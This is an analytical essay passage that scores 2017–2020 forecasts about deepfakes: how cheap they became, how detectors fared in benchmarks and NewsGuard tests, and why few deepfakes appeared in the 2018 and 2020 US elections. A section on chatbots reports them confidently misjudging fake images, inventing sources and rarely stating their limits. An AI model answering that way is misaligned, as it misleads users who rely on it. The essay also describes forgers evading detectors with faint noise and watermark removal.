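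Hwang's forecast about tailored deepfakes has not come true so far. In September 2023, the NSA, FBI and CISA reported only limited evidence of sophisticated deepfakes by states. *Deepfake It Til You Make It*, by the security company TrendAI, finds that criminals no longer need custom-built underground services because they can misuse commercial ones. In distinguishing crude fakes from tailored ones, Hwang assumed that a good fake of a chosen person required a custom model. Once an ordinary product could make one, the distinction no longer separated amateurs from well-funded campaigns.

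In the report for the NATO centre, Hwang also expected that "for the foreseeable future" many deepfakes would need human writers to produce a believable script. But language models could soon write such scripts. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at CSET, called these models "a natural tool for propagandists" in WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*.

### Were only public figures at risk?

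If a deepfake needs a thousand pictures, people with few pictures online seem safe. Hwang came close to saying this in his report for the NATO centre. He wrote that models could not simulate "anyone and anything", and that fakes would be worse when less data was available. Li told MEL Magazine that celebrities made good targets because there were so many pictures of them. Neither said that private people were safe, but readers could easily conclude that they were.

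The reassurance was already unreliable in 2019. *Snapshot Paper* said celebrities were the main victims but not the only ones, and gave the example of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose face appeared in a fake pornographic video that people shared more than 40,000 times. It also pointed out that crude fakes distress their victims even when viewers know they are fake, so having few good pictures offered limited protection.

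A lack of footage protected ordinary people from convincing fake video for longer. In 2023, Mehta and colleagues chose an ordinary person as their target, but they supplied three videos of him, each about an hour long, which few strangers could have found. Later that year, a two-minute clip became enough, which removed most of that protection. Many ordinary people have posted that much video of themselves talking or appeared in a recorded meeting.

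### When could "anyone" do it?

The earliest version of this forecast came from the creator of FakeApp, in the winter of 2017–18. According to Hwang, the creator imagined that users would pick a video, download a network for a particular face, and swap the faces "with the press of one button". The app Zao came close to this in August 2019. *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* lists face-swapping among the things easy tools could do by mid-2025, so the forecast, which had no deadline, was right.

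Li also told MEL Magazine that everyday consumers would have "perfectly real" face-swapping within a year. Zao had already met this forecast if ease of use is the only test, but forecasts about what "anyone" will be able to do are easy to get right by that test. A stricter test is whether a person without training can make a chosen target say chosen words, and the earliest good evidence of that is from September 2023.

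| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeApp's creator: face swaps at the press of a button | Winter 2017–18 | None | Easy tools by mid-2025 at the latest | Right |
| *Snapshot Paper*: the barriers will fall if the technology keeps developing | September 2019 | None | They fell | Right |
| Li: face-swapping for everyday consumers, judged on ease alone | 2019 | One year | Zao already offered it | Right |
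| The same, read as anyone making a chosen person say chosen words | 2019 | One year | Earliest good evidence from September 2023 | Too soon, by about three years |
| Hwang: crude deepfakes will become easier to make | July 2020 | None | They did | Right |
| Hwang: data and training time will limit tailored deepfakes, read as a claim about the 2020 election | July 2020 | November 2020 | AI-generated videos played a very minor role | Right, though the cause is uncertain |
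| The same, read as a lasting limit | July 2020 | None | A two-minute clip was enough by September 2023 | Not borne out |
| Hwang: the wish to avoid attribution will limit them | July 2020 | None | Legal and reputational fears still constrained propagandists in 2025 | Right |
| Hwang: tailored deepfakes by sophisticated actors will be the greater threat | July 2020 | "Over time" | Criminals use ordinary products, and evidence of state use was limited in 2023 | Not borne out |
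| Hwang: deepfakes will need human scriptwriters | May 2020 | "Foreseeable future" | Language models can write the scripts | Not borne out |
| Hwang: models cannot simulate "anyone", read as a reassurance to private people | May 2020 | None | Two minutes of video was enough by September 2023 | Not borne out |

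## Did detection fail as forecast?

Cheap, easy tools for making deepfakes matter less if software can reliably recognise what they produce. Most people who made forecasts about this between 2017 and 2020 expected detection to fail, but it can fail in several ways. A fake may be undetectable in principle because it carries no trace that any software could find. It may go undetected in practice because the available detectors fail on it or nobody runs one. Or a detector may catch it only after the audience has seen it and moved on.

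### What the forecasters claimed

On 3 October 2017, a month before the Reddit forum opened, the consultancy Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2020 AI would create "counterfeit reality" faster than it could detect it. Gartner used the phrase for convincing images, video, documents and sounds of things that never happened.

Gartner's word "outpace" is ambiguous. If it meant that forgers would be ahead in 2020, the forecast can be tested, because the best detectors should then have failed on a large share of new fakes. If it meant that the gap would grow, testing the forecast requires knowing the size of the gap in 2017, which Gartner didn't give. Its analyst Daryl Plummer also said that detection already lagged, so anyone who expected no change would also have predicted that forgers would be ahead in 2020.

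Hany Farid, quoted in ISPR's *‘We are outgunned’* (2019), said detection researchers were "outgunned" by 100 to 1, which was his estimate of how many people worked on each side in June 2019. He gave no time frame and didn't say how often detectors would fail, so his remark can't be scored as a forecast. The imbalance may have been even worse than he estimated. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) points out that anyone who trains a GAN is teaching it to beat a detector, so thousands of engineers with no interest in forgery were practising how to defeat detection.

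Hao Li made the strongest claim in his October 2019 WBUR interview, suggesting that even the best possible algorithm might be fooled within a year. In testable form, the claim is that by October 2020 somebody could make videos that no detector could tell from real ones better than chance. Li did not think this would be a disaster, and said it might be better to analyse the intention behind a video than to ask whether it was fake.

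Some forecasts about detection were optimistic. In July 2020, Tim Hwang predicted that detectors could keep crude deepfakes "largely at bay". In October 2020, Route Fifty's commentary *In a Battle of AI Versus AI, Researchers Are Preparing* described a hypothetical journalist who receives a video of a presidential candidate admitting to a crime, runs it through a special tool and learns that it is a deepfake. It said that journalists everywhere "could soon be using a tool like this".

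The makers of the blink detector were more guarded in their 2020 Scientific American article, *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*. They predicted that the contest between creating and detecting deepfakes would not end in the foreseeable future, that detection would mostly happen after a fake was out, and that developers would put a lot of effort into watermarks.

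### How a detector works

Most detectors are neural networks. Developers train them on videos labelled real or fake, adjusting the network until it gives high scores to the fakes and low scores to the real ones. Given a new video, many detectors crop each frame to the face. Some score each frame separately and average the results, while others analyse how the face changes from frame to frame. The user also needs a threshold, such as 50%, above which a video counts as fake.

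Gazis and colleagues group the useful traces into flaws within a frame, flaws in how frames follow each other, unusual patterns in the fine texture, and missing signs of life. The blink detector relied on the last kind.

Training makes the network respond to any difference between the real and fake examples, whether or not later fakes will share it. For example, a detector trained on face swaps can learn to find the seam where the new face meets the old footage. A video generated from a written description has no such seam, because the software drew the whole frame. The detector may then rate the video as unlikely to be fake, even if a person would notice something odd about it.

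Forgers can also adapt a fake to a particular detector. The *Scientific American* article describes adding noise that is too faint for people to see but causes the detector to misclassify the video. This is easier for a forger who can use the detector, since they can keep altering a video until it passes. Detectors therefore become easier to evade as more people get access to them, which Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma. They consulted ten specialists from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work, and concluded that there was no best way to resolve it.

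People can expose a fake without analysing its pixels, so they could catch even a visually flawless one. Leibowicz and colleagues mention finding the original footage, comparing other recordings of the same event, and knowing that the politician in the video was abroad at the time.

### From Facebook's challenge to the tests of 2026

In 2020, Facebook funded the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build the best detector. Scientific American reports that the top entry reached an average precision of 82.56% on the evaluation videos but an accuracy of only 65.18% on videos it hadn't seen before. These are different measures, so the gap between them isn't the size of the drop. On the unseen videos, the top entry did little better than the students who judged clips from the same collection in a study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues.

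This result supports Gartner's forecast, if the forecast meant that forgers would be ahead in 2020. The result may have overstated how well detectors worked, because the challenge used fakes that software produced in bulk. The *Scientific American* article warned that a forger who cleans up a single video by hand can remove the flaws that detectors rely on.

In 2026, Leotta and colleagues tested 15 detectors on newer fakes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Twelve of the detectors analyse faces, and all twelve had scored above 98% on FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. On videos from recent open generators, their scores fell by an average of 27 points. One fell from 99.7% to 44.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

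The other three detectors were designed for generated video but did no better, scoring between 41% and 71%. When Leotta and colleagues compressed the videos heavily, to imitate what happens to files online, the average score for all 15 detectors fell from 68% to 45%.

Retraining on the new videos helped a great deal, and seven of the nine retrained detectors scored at least 96% on them. But some then got much worse at recognising older face manipulations. The detector that had fallen to 44.8% scored only 57% on those after retraining. One detector did well on both, with 93% on the new videos and 99% on the old.

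The researchers also trained the nine detectors from scratch on videos from four generators and tested them on four others, where seven of the detectors scored between 88% and 99%. A detector therefore doesn't need examples from every new generator. What it learns can transfer between generators of a similar kind, but mostly not between generated scenes and face swaps. Gazis and colleagues still call generalising to new generators the field's central open problem.

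Leotta and colleagues tested the retrained detectors only on uncompressed files, though, and these are rare on social media.

### Detectors on pictures from the news

Most benchmarks use fakes that researchers made or commissioned. Deepfake-Eval-2024, by Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, instead uses videos collected from social media, where face swaps, lip-sync and fully generated clips all appear. Open-source detectors did much worse on it than on earlier benchmarks.

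In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They started with 15 real photographs related to the Iran war from outlets such as Reuters and *The New York Times*. They used AI to make two more versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a change that altered its meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship.

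| Detector | Real photos called AI-generated | Lightly edited photos called AI-generated | Heavily altered photos caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard says that Hive caught nine of the 15 altered photos, which is 60%, but gives the rate as 73%.)

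The two detectors that raised no false alarms also missed the most altered photos. A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. AI or Not did well on both kinds of error, though, so the detectors also differed in quality.

Fifteen photos are too few to rank the tools with confidence. ScamAI's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%, and a tool with no false alarms in 15 attempts could still have an actual rate of about 20%. The evidence that the tools disagree is stronger, since at least one detector differed from the others on 35 of the 45 images. One reason is that there is no agreement on how much AI editing makes a photo "AI-generated". Checking a picture with several tools may therefore not settle whether it is.

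The makers of the tools blamed low resolution, compression, blur and unusual lighting for the false alarms. War photographs often have all of these. False alarms also help people who want to dismiss real footage as fake.

### Why most alarms can be false

ScamAI advertises an accuracy of 95.3%, which sounds reliable. Whether it is depends on how many of the items it checks are synthetic.

Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95% of synthetic items, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of real ones. Someone uses it to check 10,000 items, of which 1 in 100 is synthetic:

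- Of the 100 synthetic items, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 real items, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495.
- It therefore raises 590 alarms, and 95 ÷ 590 is about 16%.

So about five in six alarms are false, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all items correctly. This happens because real items far outnumber fakes. More than 99.9% of the items the detector passes are real, but that isn't impressive when 99% of all items were real to begin with.

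If the detector had the average false-alarm rate that Blachez and colleagues measured, 13.33%, only about 7% of its alarms would be right. For about half to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1%. With the original error rates, using a second, identically accurate detector to check only the flagged items would raise the share of correct alarms from 16% to 78%, if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. But a blurry or compressed photo is likely to mislead both.

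The same detector is far more useful to a journalist who already has good reason to suspect a video. If half of the videos that reach a newsroom's forensic desk are fake, 95% of the detector's alarms will be right. The optimistic forecast in Route Fifty described this kind of use, while a social media platform that scans every upload resembles the first example. An accuracy figure alone is not enough to judge whether detection works, and none of the forecasts specified who would use the detector or on what material.

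### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask chatbots about suspicious pictures. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well this works in a study from February to August 2026. The researchers used AI tools to make false evidence of election fraud, including an invented federal memo about ineligible voters and a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. They then asked popular chatbots whether the fakes were authentic.

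*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, called them "uniformly bad" at the task in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Some chatbots linked the images to real events or credited them to real photographers.

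For an earlier NewsGuard test, *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked three chatbots two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks left on, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

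These results are weak evidence about whether the fakes can be detected. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, and a chatbot without a forensic tool can only judge by appearances and context. But ChatGPT's responses mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests. The failures matter because the public uses these products, and a confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer.

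In some cases, the image file contained evidence that the image was AI-generated, but the chatbot didn't check it. Since August 2026, California has required large AI companies to put hidden labels in the images they generate, but Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) found that most chatbots didn't check for them. Hendrix quotes Norden as saying that Gemini was the exception. It read the labels, did better as a result, and gave less confident answers when it found none.

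### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a mark that the generator adds to its output, either visible, like Sora's moving logo, or hidden in the pixels or sound. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how it was edited. Software can read either label without judging whether the content looks fake, which forensic detection has to do.

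A provenance record disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the attached data. A hidden watermark is harder to remove, and Gemini recognised all five of the Google images that Chomnalez and Marchl tested after removing the visible marks. But it could do this only for images made with Google's tools. A forger can also use a generator that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that an image is real.

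The 2020 prediction in *Scientific American* that watermarks would see "active development" was right, but it didn't cover how many people would use them. California's policy relies on the bolder expectation that labels will be widely used. A State Assembly analysis describes a plan to label all AI-generated content as fake and a large share of real content as real, and to show both labels prominently online. If this worked, most people would seldom need a forensic detector.

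The California AI Transparency Act, the law that starts this plan, took effect later than legislators first intended. According to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025), an amendment signed in October 2025 moved the deadline to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. The disclosure rules are now in force, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

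Companies have been slow to comply. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an audit done with the human rights group WITNESS, examined 13 companies with enough users for the California law to apply. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no public tool for checking whether their products had made a file, although the law requires one. Of the companies that had a tool, only one had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

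That is a poor result, since the easiest detection task is for a company to recognise its own marks. Members of the public have a harder task because they usually don't know which company's tool to try. Norden told Hendrix that the law doesn't require companies to use labels that other companies' tools can read. Public tools also bring back the detection dilemma, since a forger can use them to check whether a watermark is gone.

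Provenance has not yet replaced detection, though compliance may improve, since the audit measured it soon after the law took effect. In the European Union, 82 companies have signed a code of practice that commits them to building a detector, Indicator reports. All providers there had until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable in some way, which is too recent for anyone to have measured the effect. Gemini, a major product, put visible marks on its images in the spring of 2026, but Ahmed found in October that it no longer did.

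### Undetectable, undetected or too late?

Li's forecast was about what is possible in principle, and it missed its deadline. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote that, at the end of 2020, indistinguishable video did not yet seem possible. They expected the contest to end eventually, when fakes no longer contained artifacts. Retrained detectors still found artifacts in 2026, at least in uncompressed videos from open generators.

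The pessimists were much more accurate about how detection works in practice. A retrained detector could find a trace of fakery in the original file, but that doesn't help if compression has destroyed the trace, the detector in use was trained on older fakes, or the viewer asks a chatbot that doesn't check. Hwang was right that developers can train detectors on examples from popular tools, but this has not stopped crude deepfakes from spreading, as the widely viewed fake of Mark Carney shows.

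There is less evidence about timing, because benchmarks test detectors on finished files and record only their answers. The *Scientific American* article predicted that detection would "largely operate in a postmortem fashion", after fakes had emerged. A platform could in theory check every upload before publishing it, but with the detector in the base-rate example, it would block about five real items for every fake. Leibowicz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a platform runs detectors on posts that users have flagged, but by then some people have already seen them. The forecast was right, but it was a safe one because a detector can't examine a fake that doesn't exist yet.

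| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: creation will outpace detection, read as forgers being ahead | October 2017 | 2020 | The best entry in Facebook's challenge got over a third of unseen videos wrong | Right |
| The same, read as a growing gap | October 2017 | 2020 | No measurement from 2017 to compare with | Unscorable |
| Farid: detection researchers are "outgunned" | June 2019 | None | An estimate of staffing, with no predicted error rate | Unscorable |
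| Li on WBUR: the best possible algorithm will fail | 2 October 2019 | April to October 2020 | Retrained detectors still work on open generators | Not borne out |
| Hwang: detectors could keep crude deepfakes largely at bay | July 2020 | None | Retraining works in tests, but such fakes still reach millions | Not borne out |
| *Scientific American*: the contest will not end | 2020 | "Foreseeable future" | It continues | Right |
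| *Scientific American*: detection will mostly come after the fact | 2020 | None | It mostly does | Right |
| *Scientific American*: watermarking will see active development | 2020 | None | Companies use it and laws now require labels | Right |
| Route Fifty: journalists could soon use a detection tool, read as any such tool | October 2020 | "Soon" | Journalists were increasingly using them by 2021 | Right |
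| The same, read as a tool that settles whether media is real | October 2020 | "Soon" | Five tools disagreed on 35 of 45 images | Not borne out |
| Leibowicz and colleagues: the contest will end when fakes have no artifacts | 2021 | "Eventually" | Detectors still find artifacts | Not borne out |
| California's plan: labels will identify most fake and real content | 2026 | None | Seven of 13 companies had no public detection tool | Not borne out |

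## Why did the forecast deepfake elections of 2018 and 2020 not happen?

There were almost no deepfakes to detect in the American elections of 2018 and 2020, so weak detectors did little harm. Many senators, professors and intelligence officials had expected otherwise. A smaller group had expected few deepfakes or little effect from them.

### What people predicted

In July 2018, Hany Farid told the Associated Press that he expected deepfakes to start appearing in that November's midterms and in the 2020 presidential election. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was more cautious that summer. It said deepfakes were "likely less than five years away" from fooling untrained eyes and ears, according to InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*.

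Politicians were usually vaguer. Senator Marco Rubio said that threatening the United States once took aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but that a realistic fake video "could undermine our elections". Meneses lists this among the electoral warnings, along with one from Senator Ben Sasse, but the Sasse quotation is about destroyed lives, financial markets and military conflicts, and doesn't mention elections. Meneses dates the quotation to 2019 but cites a Washington Times article from December 2018.

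According to TheBlaze, that article also cited US officials at a security forum who made a much firmer forecast, that Vladimir Putin would use deepfakes to throw the 2020 election into chaos. The intelligence agencies' written threat assessment for 2019 was milder, saying that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" or similar technologies in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. Campaigns & Elections' *Deepfake Videos Pose a Long-Term Threat to Campaigns* presents this as a warning about 2020, but the sentence it quotes doesn't mention a year, and an attempt against any ally would make it true.

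The best-known line from the House hearing of 13 June 2019 was Adam Schiff's remark about viral deepfakes polluting the 2020 elections. Schiff was demanding that social media companies act in time, so the remark can't be scored as a forecast. Schiff came closer to a forecast near the end of the hearing. Russian accounts had posed as Black Lives Matter activists in 2016, and Schiff imagined foreign actors spreading fake videos of police violence in 2020, saying it was "hard to imagine that not happening".

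In testimony titled *The National Security Challenge of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deep Fakes"*, Citron (2019) asked the committee to imagine a fake of a candidate in a tight race, released the night before the 2020 election. Danielle Citron said the fake "could alter the election's outcome" if it spread widely, but did not predict that this would happen. Her article with Robert Chesney did predict that such fakes were bound to tip an outcome "sooner or later", but it set no deadline.

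One member of the committee, Jim Himes, asked David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's research programme on manipulated media, whether to expect undetectable deepfakes within one, two, five or ten years. Doermann said there was a risk of undetectable content but didn't choose a date. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told the committee that anyone could use published research to measure how fast the technology was improving and make forecasts from that.

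On the day of the hearing, *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (Diakopoulos and Johnson, 2019) described seven scenarios, including faked scandalous audio and voter intimidation. Such scenarios can help a newsroom prepare, but they aren't estimates of how likely the events are. Axios was also noncommittal that month, reporting that experts predicted there "could be a flood of fake videos" (quoted in Political Wire's *2020 Campaigns Not Ready for Deepfakes*, 2019).

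Other people made firmer predictions later in 2019. *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election* (Benson) cites a July opinion piece in which Representative Yvette Clarke claimed that deepfakes "will influence the 2020 election". Ragavan Thurairatnam, whose company had made a deepfake of the podcaster Joe Rogan, saw a "very high likelihood" that someone would use the technology to compromise the election. If that phrase means 80–95%, as "very likely" does on the intelligence scale, his forecast's Brier score is between 0.64 and 0.90.

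In September 2019, Paul Barrett of New York University put deepfakes first in a list of disinformation predictions for 2020. Common Dreams' *New Report Warns of Deepfakes and Social Media Disinformation Campaigns* (2019) says Barrett's report warned of fake videos from domestic and foreign sources. Digital Content Next's *What to expect from disinformation during the 2020 elections* (2019) says the research behind the report found less disinformation in 2018 than in 2016, but the report predicted more in a presidential election. In a 2020 survey that Meneses cites, 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would be used to mislead voters that year.

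### Why a minority expected little

The security firm Nisos searched for people selling deepfakes and, based on that search, forecast little deepfake disinformation in 2020. Meneses dates the forecast to a year before the vote, but Nisos's web page for its white paper, *Deep Fakes*, is dated April 2020.

For *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (2020), Volkert of Nisos and Ajder of Deeptrace examined more than 200 marketplaces, forums and channels on the deep and dark web and found only one notable seller of deepfakes. Free tools gave poor results, and the better methods used in laboratories were not yet available to the public. Advertising criminal deepfakes would also attract the police. They concluded that traditional methods of interfering in elections were probably more practical.

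This evidence was limited because the search was mainly in English, and an intelligence agency with its own engineers wouldn't need to buy a deepfake on a forum. But Volkert and Ajder had at least measured something that should have been visible if a wave of political deepfakes was coming.

Two other sceptics, Paris and Donovan (2019), argued in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* that successful deception had never necessarily required advanced technology. They coined the term "cheap fakes" and looked back over decades of manipulated recordings. Although they weren't forecasting any particular election, their argument implies that people who want to mislead voters will often use whatever is easiest. Tim Hwang, who had already won the cocktail bet about 2018, told Benson much the same about 2020. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, didn't expect a deepfake to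 swing the election.

The most detailed psychological argument came from Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, who told Schiff's committee in a statement that people judge a post by who shared it and whether it fits what they already believe, so extra realism adds little. In one study, almost 30% of participants fully or partly "remembered" an invented event that researchers had only described to them. Westling also noted that *Newsweek* had published worries about the end of photographic truth in 1990, the year Photoshop went on sale. People then learned about photo editing from bad examples and public scandals, and news organisations adopted rules against it.

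Both sides cited a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that was doctored to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Westling reported that the fake had about 5,000 likes and shares before people debunked it, while a single post exposing it had over 350,000. Chesney and Citron had already argued in *Deep Fakes* that many people believed the fake anyway, and that the damage was limited because the original was easy to find, journalists were paying attention and the forgery was poor. A good deepfake of a private conversation would have no original to compare it with.

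### What happened

InformationWeek found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the 2018 midterms. That autumn's most notorious doctored video appeared just after the vote and didn't require AI. The White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, tweeted a clip of CNN reporter Jim Acosta at a news conference. Someone had apparently sped up his arm movements and removed some of the sound, which made him look more aggressive towards an intern. The White House used the clip to help justify suspending his press pass.

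The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi followed in May 2019. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and showed it to fewer people. At the hearing, Clark guessed that only a tiny minority of viewers would ever learn that someone had doctored it. Westling thought the news coverage had taught millions of people to be more careful about video. Neither gave data on how many viewers had seen a correction.

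Less than three weeks before the vote, Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and the 2020 United States election* (2020) summed up the campaign: "Nothing has continued to happen." There were some deepfakes, but the best-known ones were open about being fake. The campaign group RepresentUs made advertisements in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un said that Americans were damaging their democracy without outside help. Phil Ehr, a Democratic House candidate in Florida who went on to lose badly, used a deepfake to show an opponent saying invented words, then explained what he had done.

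Most deceptive fakes were crude. In August 2020, a White House aide tweeted a video in which Joe Biden seemed to sleep through a television interview. According to TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable*, someone had placed Biden's face over the singer Harry Belafonte's in a 2011 interview. A presenter confirmed that the video was fake, and Twitter flagged it. Donald Trump also tweeted a video of Biden sticking out his tongue. It counts as a deepfake if machine learning produced it, but it did not resemble the convincing false confession that forecasters had described.

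AI did contribute to one smear, a dossier on the business dealings of Biden's son Hunter. Its named author, Martin Aspen, was invented, and his portrait was AI-generated. The portrait doesn't show a real person, so it counts as a malicious political deepfake only under Meneses's broader definition.

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid: fakes will start to appear in the midterms | July 2018 | November 2018 | No known case in the midterms | Too soon |
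| Farid: they will appear in the presidential election, counting openly labelled ones | July 2018 | November 2020 | RepresentUs and Ehr used them | Right |
| The same, counting only convincing deceptive ones | July 2018 | November 2020 | A fake Biden robocall came in January 2024 | Too soon, by about three years |
| Center for a New American Security: fakes will fool untrained people | Summer 2018 | Summer 2023 | Difficult face swaps fooled most viewers in 2020 | Right |
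| Rubio: a fake video "could" undermine elections | By 2019 | None | "Could" fits any outcome | Unscorable |
| Sasse: deepfakes could destroy lives and spur conflicts | December 2018 | None | No stated threshold | Unscorable |
| US officials: Putin will use deepfakes to cause chaos in 2020 | December 2018 | November 2020 | No known case | Not borne out |
| Threat assessment: adversaries will probably attempt to use deepfakes | January 2019 | None | Fake Zelenskyy surrender in March 2022 | Right |
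| Schiff: foreign fakes of police violence | June 2019 | 2020 | No known case | Not borne out |
| Citron: a deepfake "could" tip the 2020 election | June 2019 | November 2020 | "Could" fits any outcome | Unscorable |
| Chesney and Citron: fakes are bound to tip an election | 2019 | "Sooner or later" | No clear case | Not borne out |
| Clarke: deepfakes will influence the 2020 election | July 2019 | November 2020 | No sign that they did | Not borne out |
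| Thurairatnam: very likely use to compromise the election | 2019 | November 2020 | No known case | Not borne out |
| Nisos: no widespread use in disinformation | 2019 or early 2020 | November 2020 | None | Right |
| Hwang: attackers will mostly use cheaper methods | 2019 | November 2020 | They did | Right |
| Horowitz: a deepfake won't swing the election | 2019 | November 2020 | None did | Right |
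| Westling: society will adapt without broad new laws | June 2019 | None | States passed laws, so nobody can tell | Unscorable |

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Meneses credits the warnings, though exaggerated, with helping to keep malicious deepfakes out of the 2020 election. He also credits the new platform rules and state laws, a more alert public, and the difficulty of making deepfakes. Barrett suggested after the vote that the warnings may have convinced would-be forgers that people would quickly expose their clips.

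This explanation is convenient for anyone whose forecast failed, because it lets them call the warnings a success whether or not deepfakes appeared. Meneses wrote the paper within three months of the election, mostly from press reports and earlier research, and had no interviews with people who had considered making a deepfake and decided against it.

The platforms' rules can't explain most of the low demand for political deepfakes, which Volkert and Ajder had already found by early February 2020. Facebook had announced its policy only that January, and Twitter announced its own in February. There is also little sign that the platforms used these rules. In a review of its work around the election, Twitter said it had labelled 300,000 tweets as potentially misleading, but it didn't mention deepfakes. Meneses also cites Facebook's claim that AI found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed, but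 that doesn't show whether AI could find deepfakes.

Meneses suggests that detection software very likely stopped several deepfakes before anyone saw them, but the software of the time was probably not accurate enough. The winner of Facebook's own detection challenge misclassified over a third of unseen videos. If each deepfake had a two-in-three chance of being stopped, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all of ten attempts would be less than 2%. The platforms could have silently blocked one or two deepfakes, but if there had been many, some should have got through.

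The laws had limited reach. California's let candidates sue over deceptive fakes distributed within 60 days of an election, and Texas made it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake video intended to influence one. Meneses found no such laws in the other states. State laws could also do little about foreign forgers. When a congressman asked at Schiff's hearing how American law could reach someone abroad, Citron answered that it couldn't. The federal law that Trump signed in December 2019 called for reports on foreign deepfakes and a prize for detection research, but didn't ban anything.

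Meneses considers public awareness perhaps the least important factor. The main evidence for it is that universities and charities put more effort into studying disinformation, which doesn't show that forgers were deterred. The warnings also didn't cause the technical difficulty of making a deepfake, as Meneses partly concedes, and that difficulty fits the rival explanation just as well.

The 2018 midterms came before the platform rules and the state laws, so those measures can't explain the absence of deepfakes that year, even if they kept deepfakes out in 2020. The comparison isn't perfect, since face-swap software was less than a year old in 2018 and a presidential election is a more tempting target than a midterm.

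Other countries had fewer defences, but none of Meneses's examples from abroad was a deepfake that an opponent used to swing a vote. The video of Gabon's president was probably real. In Delhi, the fake videos showed a politician asking people to vote for his own party. In Italy, a satirical television show made a fake video of the politician Matteo Renzi, which some viewers thought was real.

### Was simple deception enough?

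The rival view is that people who wanted to mislead voters already had methods that worked, so deepfakes would have taken more effort for little gain. Slowing down a video, for example, takes minutes and requires no training data. This explains why political deepfakes were so rare in both 2018 and 2020, and in countries without special rules as well as in the United States.

Any explanation also has to account for the many other deepfakes people were making. Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes 'growing rapidly online,' new report warns*. Most were pornographic. Thousands of people therefore had the software and some skill. But a pornographic fake can satisfy its audience and hurt its victim even if everyone knows it is fake, so mediocre tools were good enough.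 A false confession by a candidate is useless unless voters believe it, and the same tools were not good enough to convince them.

The two explanations can also be combined. Facebook's new rule applied to media made with AI, and Volkert and Ajder thought it was unclear how well it would handle crude edits. A forger who knew the rule therefore had a reason to make a cheapfake instead of a deepfake. If forgers switched for that reason, the warnings reduced the number of deepfakes but not necessarily the amount of deception.

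The record suggests that the main reasons were poor tools and easy alternatives, and that the warnings made at most a modest difference in 2020. Cheapfakes succeeded, but nobody released a good deepfake, so we don't know whether one would have added anything.

### What would settle it?

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If the warnings prevented deepfakes | If simple deception was enough |
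|---|---|---|
| Platforms' records of blocked uploads | Many malicious political deepfakes | Few or none |
| Accounts from campaign staff and propagandists | They wanted to use deepfakes but feared exposure or punishment | They saw no need for them |
| Places with and without rules | More deepfakes where rules are weak | Few in both |
| Experiments comparing a deepfake with a crude edit making the same claim | The deepfake persuades more people | Both persuade about equally |

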